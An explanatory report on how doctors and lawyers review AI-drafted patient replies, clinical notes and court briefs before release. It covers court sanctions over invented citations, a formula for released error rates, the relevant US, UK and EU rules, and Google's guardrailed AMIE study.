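# Human review of AI-drafted medical and legal work before release

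## How a system of AI drafts and human approval works

Hospitals and law firms now use language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to written instructions, to draft documents such as replies to patients, consultation notes and court briefs. A doctor or lawyer reads each draft, can edit or discard it, and is responsible for the version that is released. How well this works depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how often the professional notices the errors, and how often the professional makes a good draft worse.

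Much of what AI drafts in medicine is paperwork. Of the 1,342 US physicians who answered a question about their current uses of AI in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Another use was drafting replies to patients' messages, which rose from 9% in 2024 to 19%. Many visit notes now begin as a recording of the consultation, which software turns into a draft. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic record system, have adopted such a tool, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). Clinicians at Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital group, also use AI to draft plain-language explanations of test results (Memorial Hermann, 2026).

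Lawyers use AI at least as widely. In Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), 83% of the more than 700 lawyers who answered the survey use it at work. Research is the most common task. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 80% of legal professionals who use generative AI use it for research. For drafting, NY Daily Record (2026) reports figures of 59% for briefs or memos, 55% for correspondence and 49% for contracts.

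### A patient's message

In the spring of 2024, a patient of the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands wrote to the hospital after a norovirus infection, evidently to ask how long to wait before sending in a stool sample. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) tracks 919 exchanges, including this one, from the message's arrival to the reply.

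Software first sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, the block of instructions that goes to the model. The software combined this prompt with the message and selected facts from the patient's record, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. OpenAI's GPT-4 model then wrote a draft. The physician opened the message, saw the draft with it, and chose to start from either the draft or a blank reply. No one could send the draft directly from that screen.

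The AI draft said that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, so it would be best to send the sample after that. In the reply, the physician advised waiting four weeks instead, named the test as calprotectin (a protein that rises when the bowel is inflamed), and added that a high value might call for further cultures.

A physician could judge from the screen alone whether the draft fitted the question and read well. To check the advice, the physician also needed to know how long the virus persists, from memory or a reference work, and what the sample was for, since the right waiting time depends on what the laboratory will measure. The Groningen physicians also had no access to the prompts, so they could not see the model's instructions.

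A reviewer can't always verify a draft from the patient summary alone. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) includes an anonymised example of the summaries its models received along with patients' messages. It lists six active prescriptions for a woman in her late thirties, two of them for spironolactone, in 100 mg and 50 mg tablets. The summary doesn't show whether she takes both or whether one replaced the other. A draft that mentioned her dose could match the summary and still be wrong, and the reviewer would have to check the prescription history or ask her to find out.

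The Groningen physicians started from the draft in 58% of replies. They kept more than a tenth of its wording in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. Heavy editing seems to be normal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 US studies of AI-drafted replies and found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Larger systems also require human approval. At WashU, the medical school in St Louis that shares a record system with the hospital group BJC HealthCare, the software drafts thousands of replies a month, and a member of the care team reviews, edits or discards each one.

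### A court brief

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion, a request for urgent court orders, in the federal bankruptcy court in New York. The firm acted for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, who were trying to trace assets for the victims of online fraud. Lawyers had used an AI tool in preparing the motion. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, had to explain to the judge what happened next, in a letter filed in the case, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). He did not name the tool or say what instructions the lawyers gave it.

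A lawyer who reviews such a draft sees finished prose. Most legal points end in a citation that gives the case name, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and year, and often a few quoted words in brackets. A false citation looks just like a true one. To check it, the reviewer has to open the decision, confirm that the details match, search for the quoted words, and read enough around them to tell whether the court held what the brief claims. Traditionally, a junior lawyer prints the cases and checks the brief against them line by line, and then a more senior lawyer does the same, as Joe Patrice describes in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026).

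The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. The firm also had a general citation review. Dietderich told the judge that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had then missed the errors. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors a week after the filing.

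Patrice counts roughly 40 corrections in the list attached to the letter, covering the motion and several accompanying documents. One changed a citation in the motion from volume 503 of the bankruptcy reports and the year 2014 to volume 543 and 2016. The motion also quoted a decision, *In re Team Systems International*, as finding that the defendants' conduct had "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction replaced those words with different ones from another page. Some of the corrections fix punctuation or cross-references, and Dietderich attributed some of the mistakes to manual error.

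The two cases differ in who else might notice a mistake. Court decisions are public, and an opponent has a strong reason to look them up. A patient who receives a wrong reply usually has neither the knowledge nor the motive to check it, so an error the physician misses may never be noticed.

### What counts as an error

A *hallucination* is a statement that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. For example, while the Groningen team was still adjusting its prompts, the model rendered "hearing loss" in Dutch as "no ears". In law, the typical hallucination is a quotation that does not appear in the decision cited for it. Dietderich's definition covers only fabricated citations, misquoted authorities and non-existent sources, so it would leave out a false statement about a client's affairs or a patient's medication.

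An *omission* is something the draft should have contained but did not. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet. The doctor instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A legal equivalent would be a brief that relies on a favourable decision without mentioning that a higher court has since reversed it.

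The review *For the record* points out that omissions in AI-drafted clinical notes are harder to find than false statements, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A reviewer may stop at a false sentence and look it up, but if the draft omits a question about pregnancy, a physician who reads it before considering the case may never think to ask.

AI drafts also seem to leave out questions regularly, at least when the model is small. Seegmiller and colleagues compared clinicians' replies with drafts from three small models that had received only minimal guidance. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% of the drafts. The drafts contained a medical assessment 89% of the time, against 34% for the clinicians. Training the models on examples built around such themes raised the rate of questions to 29% for symptoms and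 20% for medication.

A *consequential error* is a hallucination, omission or other mistake that could harm someone by changing what the reader does. If a draft told the woman with two spironolactone prescriptions to keep taking both tablets, when her doctor had meant one to replace the other, she would take the wrong dose. In a brief, an invented quotation about when a court may freeze assets is consequential because a judge who trusted it could make an order based on a rule that no court had stated. Many errors are not consequential. "No ears" would puzzle a patient without misleading anyone, and the motion's citation of page 33 of a decision instead of page 36 would delay a reader by a minute or so. Deciding which errors are consequential takes judgment, and two organisations that decide differently will report different error rates for the same drafts.

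### When the review takes place

In *pre-release review*, a human reads each draft and approves, edits or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Groningen and WashU both work this way, as did Sullivan & Cromwell's policy on paper. In *retrospective review*, a human checks outputs after their release. Sullivan & Cromwell did this too, rechecking all its filings in the case after its opponent complained. It found further mistakes, which it attributed to people, not AI. By then the motion had been before the court for a week. Retrospective review can lead to a correction or reveal a pattern, but it cannot prevent the first reader from relying on the error.

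In *sampled review*, a human checks only a chosen share of outputs, say one reply in twenty. The other two terms describe when review happens, and sampling can be done at either time, before release or after it. Sampling before release protects only the documents in the sample, so the other nineteen replies go out as the model wrote them.

### The released error rate

Four quantities describe what pre-release review achieves:

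- The *draft error rate*, p, is the share of drafts with at least one consequential error before review.
- The *catch rate*, d, is the share of those erroneous drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- The *damage rate*, b, is the share of sound drafts into which the reviewer introduces a consequential error.
- The *released error rate*, r, is the share of outputs with a consequential error after review.

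They are related as follows:

r = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)b

A document can be released with an error in two ways, and the formula adds the two. The first term covers drafts that were wrong (p) and that the reviewer failed to correct (1 − d). The second covers drafts that were correct (1 − p) and that the reviewer made wrong (b).

All four quantities count documents, regardless of how many mistakes each contains. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion would count as one erroneous draft, as would a brief with a single invented quotation. A draft therefore counts as caught only if no consequential error remains after review. If a lawyer corrected all but one of the false quotations in a brief and then released it, the brief would still count as erroneous.

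Reviewers often edit in a hurry and can introduce errors into a correct draft. People easily forget the rate at which this happens, the damage rate, because they think review can only help. A physician may change a correct waiting time because they have the wrong test in mind, and a lawyer may replace a correct citation with a mistaken one from memory.

Take some assumed values: 5% of drafts contain a consequential error, the reviewer catches 40% of these, and the reviewer spoils 1% of the sound drafts. Then

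r = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.03 + 0.0095 = 0.0395, or 3.95%.

Of 10,000 drafts, 500 would be wrong before review. The reviewer would correct 200 of these and miss 300, but would also introduce errors into 95 of the 9,500 sound drafts. As a result, 395 erroneous documents would be released, compared with 500 without review. A reviewer who catches two in five bad drafts therefore lowers the released error rate by only about a fifth, because the new errors offset nearly half of the corrections. As drafts improve, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more sound drafts to spoil, and beyond a break-even point review adds more errors than it removes.

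An organisation can estimate p, one of the three quantities on the right-hand side, before any patient or client is involved. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that the Groningen team tried each version of its prompts on at least 20 past messages per category, and that six physicians then tested the system for three months in a dummy environment. Such testing estimates how frequent errors are, and a team may lower p for later drafts by rewriting its prompts after a poor result, as Groningen's did. Any error the model still makes after deployment goes out unless someone catches it, and review can do so before the error reaches a patient or a court. The choice between testing and review therefore depends on d and b as well as on p.

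## Find out what the law requires a human to check

Before an organisation weighs testing against review, it has to find out which drafts the law requires someone to review. Every paper filed in court must be reviewed. In medicine, the requirement depends on the document. Some US states require a physician to review algorithm-generated refusals to pay for treatment, while California lets clinics send patients unreviewed AI messages if they are labelled as AI-generated. None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Judges, who keep receiving briefs with invented citations, have described the reviewer's work in the most detail.

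### The lawyer's signature

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers filed in US federal civil cases. A lawyer who presents a brief certifies, to the best of a belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. An invented decision is not existing law. The rule does not mention AI, but a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief however they got there, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

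Good faith is usually no defence, because courts ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, cites appeals court authority that negligence is enough for a sanction, such as a fine or a reprimand. But the federal appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith when the judge, rather than the opponent, raises the problem and the lawyer has had no chance to withdraw the filing.

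Rule 11 covers only court papers. Contracts, advice and letters to clients fall under the rules of professional conduct, which require competence and the supervision of staff. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. It is guidance, and each state's own rules prevail over it. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer uses software to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer does not necessarily have to read the whole set after testing the software on a smaller subset, comparing its summaries with the contracts and finding them accurate. Unusually for rules in this field, the opinion lets a good test result replace review of each output. None of the courts in the decisions described below extended the same latitude to citations.

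The English rule is similar to the American one. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited non-existent authorities. It held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI-assisted research have the same duty. In one of the two cases, a solicitor had relied on his client's research without verifying it. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take effective measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

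### What a proper check would have been

Five lawyers signed the briefs at issue in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas about cursor images on websites. One of them had twice asked ChatGPT for cases to defend an expert witness whom the other side wanted to exclude. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour. The resulting brief misstated or invented authority in eleven places. It cited one decision that does not exist, under the case number of a Social Security appeal the judge herself had handled. It also included an invented quotation from a real decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, saying that an expert's mistaken reading of a patent was no reason to exclude the testimony. The court in that case had upheld the exclusion of an expert's opinion partly because the expert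 had misread the patent.

The judge found that all five had broken Rule 11 and admonished them publicly, but graded the penalties:

| Lawyer | Part in the filing | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Used ChatGPT, checked nothing, told no one | $5,000 fine; lost permission to appear in the court; had to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read the briefs | $3,000 fine; had to write checking procedures for his firm |
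| Senior colleague | Did not read the briefs; was abroad on holiday | $3,000 fine |
| Local lawyer | Read them on the day they were due; checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior lawyer | Made small edits; had no instruction to check the law | None |

According to the court, a proper check would have confirmed that each case existed and supported the point for which the brief cited it. The local lawyer explained that he had read both documents in full and understood the arguments, but had looked up none of the quotations or citations because none caught his attention. In an earlier filing, he had noticed an incomplete citation, found the case and corrected it. He was checking only what looked wrong, and invented citations usually look right, so even a careful read-through may catch almost none of them.

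The Law Society of Ontario asked the same two questions when a suspended lawyer filed AI-written papers in his own disciplinary case. It asked whether some of the decisions he cited existed, and how the cited paragraphs in others related to his point. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that the tribunal ordered him to pay that amount. The second question takes longer to answer, and it matters more as models improve. A founder of a database of such cases told Law Times that newer models produce more realistic citations and often cite real cases that are irrelevant.

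Judge Chung's (2026) opinion in *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* gives the fullest answer on how thorough the check has to be. It is a precedent of the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. A lawyer had taken summaries of eight agency decisions from someone who was not a lawyer, edited them for readability and put them in his brief. Seven summaries were inaccurate, and the eighth described a decision that did not exist. Even after the government listed the errors in its reply, the lawyer did not open the decisions. He told the court that the mistakes were immaterial, although the summaries were the main support for one of his arguments.

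The court reprimanded him under Pennsylvania's competence rule, without deciding whether he had also broken the signature rule. It held that competence required him to check all the citations before he signed, but did not require perfection. The court wrote that mistakes happen, and that there would have been no case against him if he had made reasonable efforts to ensure that the first brief was reliable. One of the three judges wanted a harsher penalty.

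*McCarthy* therefore sets a standard for the lawyer's checking but doesn't require the brief to be free of errors. A lawyer who opens every cited decision but overlooks one misquotation has probably met the standard, although the brief would still count towards the released error rate. Opening none of the decisions breaches the standard even if every citation happens to be sound, though in that case nobody is likely to find out.

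### Delegated checks and late drafts

Law firms usually give citation checking to junior staff, but courts have not accepted this as a substitute for the signer's own check. In *Lifetime Well*, a New York lawyer with three business days to file a motion asked a newly hired law clerk to confirm all the citations, and the clerk assured her that this had been done. The clerk had used Lexis+ AI and Protégé, research tools made by a legal publisher, and the motion contained at least eight faulty citations. Kearney called the signing lawyer the "final auditor" of every legal and factual claim, whatever the firm's staffing or workflow, and held that she could not leave that task to a trusted subordinate. Chung was less strict, saying that others' research can help a lawyer who supervises and vets it properly. A firm that wants to satisfy both judges can let a junior do the first check, but the signer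 has to look at the authorities too.

The rule is hardest on local counsel, who often receive drafts late. A lawyer from another state can generally appear in a federal court only alongside local counsel, a member of that court's own bar who signs and vouches for the papers. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third was local counsel, who told the court that he had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

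Other courts have treated local counsel in much the same way. The local lawyer in *Lifetime Well* had signed without reading the case law, and he was also not fined. The one in Kansas paid the smallest fine. In both cases the judge counted the lawyer's admission of fault and the changes he had made since in his favor. But all three courts found a violation, and none accepted lateness as an excuse. Legally, a lawyer in this position is expected to ask for more time or decline to sign.

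For someone designing a review step, the arrangement the two *Lifetime Well* lawyers made afterwards is more useful than the fines. The New York firm agreed to send every future filing to local counsel at least 48 hours before the deadline, with a table of authorities and a copy of each decision, statute and secondary source. The local lawyer would then review the filing more thoroughly and certify that he had done so. This gives him the time and sources he had lacked to check the filing.

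In a second Delaware case, in the Court of Chancery, opposing lawyers pointed out invented quotations in a firm's brief. The next day the firm filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, held that counsel could not meet the duty to inquire by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She ordered the lawyer to state who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, which research tools the checkers had used, whether any lawyer had read the cited text, and whether the checkers' corrections had made it into the final version. A firm that records these facts for each filing could answer such an order within a day, and would also learn where its checks fail.

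Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired that firm's AI subcommittee and had left citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm had a policy on AI use, and more than 200 of its staff had gone through training. According to Brinsa, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm.

### Medical messages and refusals of care

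US medicine has no general counterpart to the Rule 11 certificate. A physician's liability for sending a patient a harmful reply falls mainly under negligence law, where the test is whether a reasonably careful physician would have acted the same way. Statutes add narrower duties.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. These messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

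As enacted, the law does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require the provider to open the patient's record. Had the Groningen hospital been in California, a physician who skimmed the draft about the stool sample and sent it would probably have qualified for the exemption, just like the one who corrected the waiting time. The exemption also deprives the patient of a warning that might have prompted a second question. That loss is worth accepting if the reviewer catches most errors. But if the reviewer catches only 10%, the patient receives 90% of the model's errors, under a physician's name and without the warning. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of US legislation on human review, Khan (2026) notes more generally that even a cursory review can become an "escape clause" from disclosure.

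Some states require a human to review refusals of care. Washington's SB 5395, passed in 2026, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, and Texas went further in 2025 and banned the use of algorithms to deny benefits, according to Khan. Since January 2025, California has allowed only physicians and other qualified professionals to deny care as not medically necessary. These laws focus on refusals because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, whereas a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. An organisation that drafts decisions with AI must therefore sort the drafts by outcome before it decides how to review them.

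The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses human review for another purpose, to decide whether software counts as a medical device and so comes under its regulation. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, so it remains a device even if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

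The FDA's test requires software to let a physician check its recommendation, but doesn't require the physician to do so. A tool that displays only a recommended dose gives the physician nothing to check. A tool that also displays the guideline, the patient's kidney function and the calculation passes, even if no physician ever reads the calculation.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer than the American statutes to requiring effective review. It requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

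They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls *automation bias*. A reviewer can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the task. A hospital that gave this work to staff who had no power to reject a recommendation would breach that article, even if someone looked at every output.

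Much of the drafting discussed here falls outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not AI that helps advocates write briefs. The list also includes emergency patient triage. Other medical software is high-risk mainly when it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. A tool that only tidies up visit notes may fall into neither category.

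As adopted, the Act applies Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Older guides give the original dates, so the current consolidated text of the Act is a safer source for planning.

Some American bills that Khan describes try to set conditions that let a reviewer disagree with a machine. A 2025 federal proposal would give healthcare workers the right to override decision-support software when their professional judgment favours doing so. SB 947, a Californian bill on employment decisions, would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence about the worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation. Another bill, on critical infrastructure, at one stage barred employers from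 using performance targets that push staff to accept the model's output, but it no longer includes that ban. Each of these measures addresses a reason why reviewers miss errors, which a bare requirement for "human review" does not, but they also cost more to comply with.

No statute or decision described here deals with the damage rate. A physician who changes a correct draft into a wrong one has still read and reviewed it under AB 3030, so the clinic keeps its exemption.

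### Who answers for a missed error

Courts and legislatures have good reasons to hold a named professional responsible. The signer is the last person who can stop the document, and can always refuse to sign, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas pointed out to the two lawyers who had signed without reading. If the software company, the drafter and the firm shared responsibility, each could assume that another had checked. Having a named signer also gives an injured client or patient someone to hold accountable, and lets a judge rely on a brief without looking up every case it cites.

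It is less certain whether the threat of sanctions improves checking. Kearney noted that violations persist despite repeated judicial warnings and wide publicity, with fines of $1,000 to $10,000 now routine. One lawyer who had practiced for nearly 40 years asked a court to limit a new fine to $950 because he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, according to an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). However, published cases include only the failures, so nobody can count the lawyers who checked a cited decision because they had read about someone else's fine.

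The main objection is that the named person may have had no real chance to prevent the error. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the worker takes the blame for the system's failure. Khan applies the idea to health workers who follow a wrong recommendation, and asks whether they had the training to interpret it and the right to reject it. A 2026 California bill, AB 2575, would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. That would remove an injustice, but it could also give reviewers less reason to look closely unless the liability passed to whoever chose the system and set the workload.

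The objection has less force in court work than in medicine. A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation and see whether the decision exists. A physician who approves a reply may lack the fact that would expose the error, as with the two spironolactone prescriptions, and may have no say in how many messages arrive or how the software summarises the record. Power differences matter in law too. The Kansas judge accepted that the junior lawyer's superiors had put him in an untenable position, since he was in no place to second-guess a colleague with 30 years' experience, and she gave him only the admonishment.

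The lead lawyer argued that his firm's outright ban on AI should excuse him. The judge rejected this because the ban came with no training, enforcement or verification, and could not bind a co-author from another firm. She quoted Formal Opinion 512, under which managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI and supervisors must see that staff are trained, and ordered the lawyer to produce procedures that would ensure accurate citations. Both the federal Rule 11 and the Delaware Court of Chancery's version also make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

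Organisations can themselves narrow the gap between responsibility and control. A hospital or firm that makes one person responsible for a draft should also give that person the sources behind it, enough time to consult them and the authority to hold the document back.

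## Choose who approves what, and at which point

The law usually determines who is responsible for a released document, but it leaves the organisation to design most of the approval step. The organisation must decide what a patient or client may receive from the model before approval, and how much of the model's work the reviewer approves at a time. It must also decide who the reviewer is, whether the reviewer thinks the case through before seeing the draft, and what happens if the reviewer rejects the draft or never responds.

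Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Physicians supervised it differently in two studies. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), AMIE interviewed actors playing patients but could only ask questions, and a physician approved all advice afterwards. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE could tell real patients at a Boston clinic what might be wrong with them while a physician watched.

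### What the model may say before approval

A reviewer can hold a brief or an email until it is ready for release, but a conversation is harder to hold back because the patient reads each reply as it arrives. Vedadi and colleagues therefore barred the model from giving individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test or a referral. They call this version guardrailed AMIE.

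In guardrailed AMIE, a dialogue program first collects the patient's symptoms and history. It then forms provisional diagnoses, asks questions to help tell them apart, and summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct any errors. A separate guardrail program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, trying up to three times. After the conversation, another program drafts a medical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message that explains both to the patient.

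It can be hard to tell a question from advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. In the new test, the physicians who rated the conversations found no individual advice in 90% of them and only doubtful cases in the rest. In one doubtful case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. People working under the same restriction broke it more clearly. One physician in a comparison group told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood work was on its way before the overseeing physician had agreed to it.

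Withholding advice keeps a wrong diagnosis from the patient, but it also delays urgent advice. In one test conversation, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. AMIE asked about her meals, weight and medication, then summarised her answers and asked whether it had missed anything. She then mentioned for the first time that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding. The overseeing physician later added safety advice to the message, but a real patient might have waited hours for it. A clinic that adopts this design therefore needs an exception, such as a fixed text that its physicians approve in advance and that tells patients with certain warning signs to seek emergency care at once.

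### Sentence, document or decision

The overseeing physician uses the "clinician cockpit", a screen that Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten doctors. It shows the conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit any part of the note or the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The physician can thus change single sentences, but in approving the advice they decide whether this patient should receive it. Other systems use a smaller unit of review. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation.

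Approving a draft claim by claim makes the reviewer stop at each one. That suits citations, since each one either supports the brief's point or doesn't. But it does little to catch omissions, because a lawyer can approve every citation in a brief without noticing what the brief leaves out. Someone who has to approve the decision must ask what the patient or the court should do next, which makes them more likely to notice an omission. In the AMIE test, physicians often edited drafts to add advice to seek more urgent care. For a brief, a firm can have one person approve each citation and another approve the argument as a whole.

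### Who approves

Vedadi and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians as overseers. All had supervised other clinicians, and their median experience was 12 years. But experience helps only if the reviewer also has the facts, and these physicians never met the patient. If the conversation left something out, they could only ask for another consultation. At K Health, another telehealth company, a chatbot interviews the patient, and the clinician who reviews the transcript then deals with the patient directly and can ask for any missing facts.

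In the Boston study, the people who approved the treatment didn't always see the AI's part in it. Some of the clinic's physicians were residents, who are still in training, and a senior physician had to oversee each resident's plan. The researchers sent AMIE's transcript only to the resident, because residents there work with several seniors and the pairings are unpredictable. A senior could therefore approve a plan influenced by the AI conversation without reading that conversation. The same can happen in a law firm if a partner doesn't know which passages of a brief came from a model.

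Some systems use several reviewers. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India and passes the ones it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The nurse-midwives can correct one another, but they don't receive questions that the bot answers confidently but wrongly.

### Whether the reviewer thinks first

A physician who starts from a proposed diagnosis may look mainly for evidence that supports it. Doctors call this anchoring, and the supervisors in Boston warned the researchers about it in interviews. The cockpit displays AMIE's diagnosis next to the transcript, so a physician can read it before the transcript. A stricter version would hide the diagnosis and the plan until the physician had read the transcript and entered a provisional diagnosis.

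A citation checker can do something similar without special software. The checker opens the decision, writes one sentence stating what the court held, and only then reads the brief's description of the holding.

Both methods use up some of the time that the draft was supposed to save. Experiments are needed to measure how much they raise the catch rate. They make most sense where an error would be serious and a fluent draft could easily persuade the reviewer, and would be a waste of time for a reply about parking at the clinic.

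### When the reviewer says no, or says nothing

Guardrailed AMIE sends the patient no advice until a physician signs off. This is the safer default, but if the physician is ill or overloaded, the patient hears nothing. A clinic that copies the design should set a time limit after which the case passes to someone else. The opposite default, which releases the draft unless someone objects by a deadline, would let more unreviewed messages out when staff are busiest.

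Reviewers also need a practical way to reject a draft. Overseeing physicians told Vedadi and colleagues that the two options on the screen were too few, and that they wanted to be able to call the patient, order a test or arrange emergency care. If the only alternative to sending a doubtful message is to book another consultation, a reviewer may well send the message.

A draft revised after a rejection needs another complete review, because people who correct a draft tend to look at the errors already listed, and the list may be incomplete. In *ai hallucinations*, on the news site Techdirt, Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. The corrected brief in the Delaware Chancery case also kept its false statements of law.

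### How guardrailed AMIE performed

The test used 60 invented cases. Patient actors played each case once each with AMIE, a physician new to independent practice, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. AMIE and the clinicians all had to withhold individual advice and then write the same kind of note and message. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had taken the history. Nineteen other physicians then rated the results, and software graded the diagnoses against the known answers.

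| Result | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favourable overall rating after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

AMIE produced the best drafts, but the physicians' review of them was much weaker. The raters considered the overseeing physician's final decision appropriate in only 50% of AMIE's cases, against 40% and 28% in the two comparison groups. In 43% of AMIE's cases, they thought the physician had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

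The physicians' edits improved the rated quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. Edits helped more often when a person had written the draft, in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 17% of the others. Those rates are close to the 22% of AMIE's cases in which edits lowered the rating, although a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a consequential error. Vedadi and colleagues point out that part of the decline could be a statistical effect. If a draft scores very well partly by luck, its next score will probably be lower even if the edit did no harm.

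Reviewers did better with hallucinations. AMIE's notes contained false details at a rate of 12.5%, similar to the rates at which the human groups misremembered what patients had told them (14% and 21%). In one case AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that the overseeing physicians consistently corrected such errors. The physicians could check the notes against the transcript on the same screen, but they had no similar reference for choosing between two plausible diagnoses.

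Overseeing AMIE took about 60% of the physician time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, a saving of about 40%. Physicians rejected the message in 7% of cases. If each of those cases then needed a full consultation, the average would rise to 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 of a consultation, and the saving would fall to about a third. The physicians also described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

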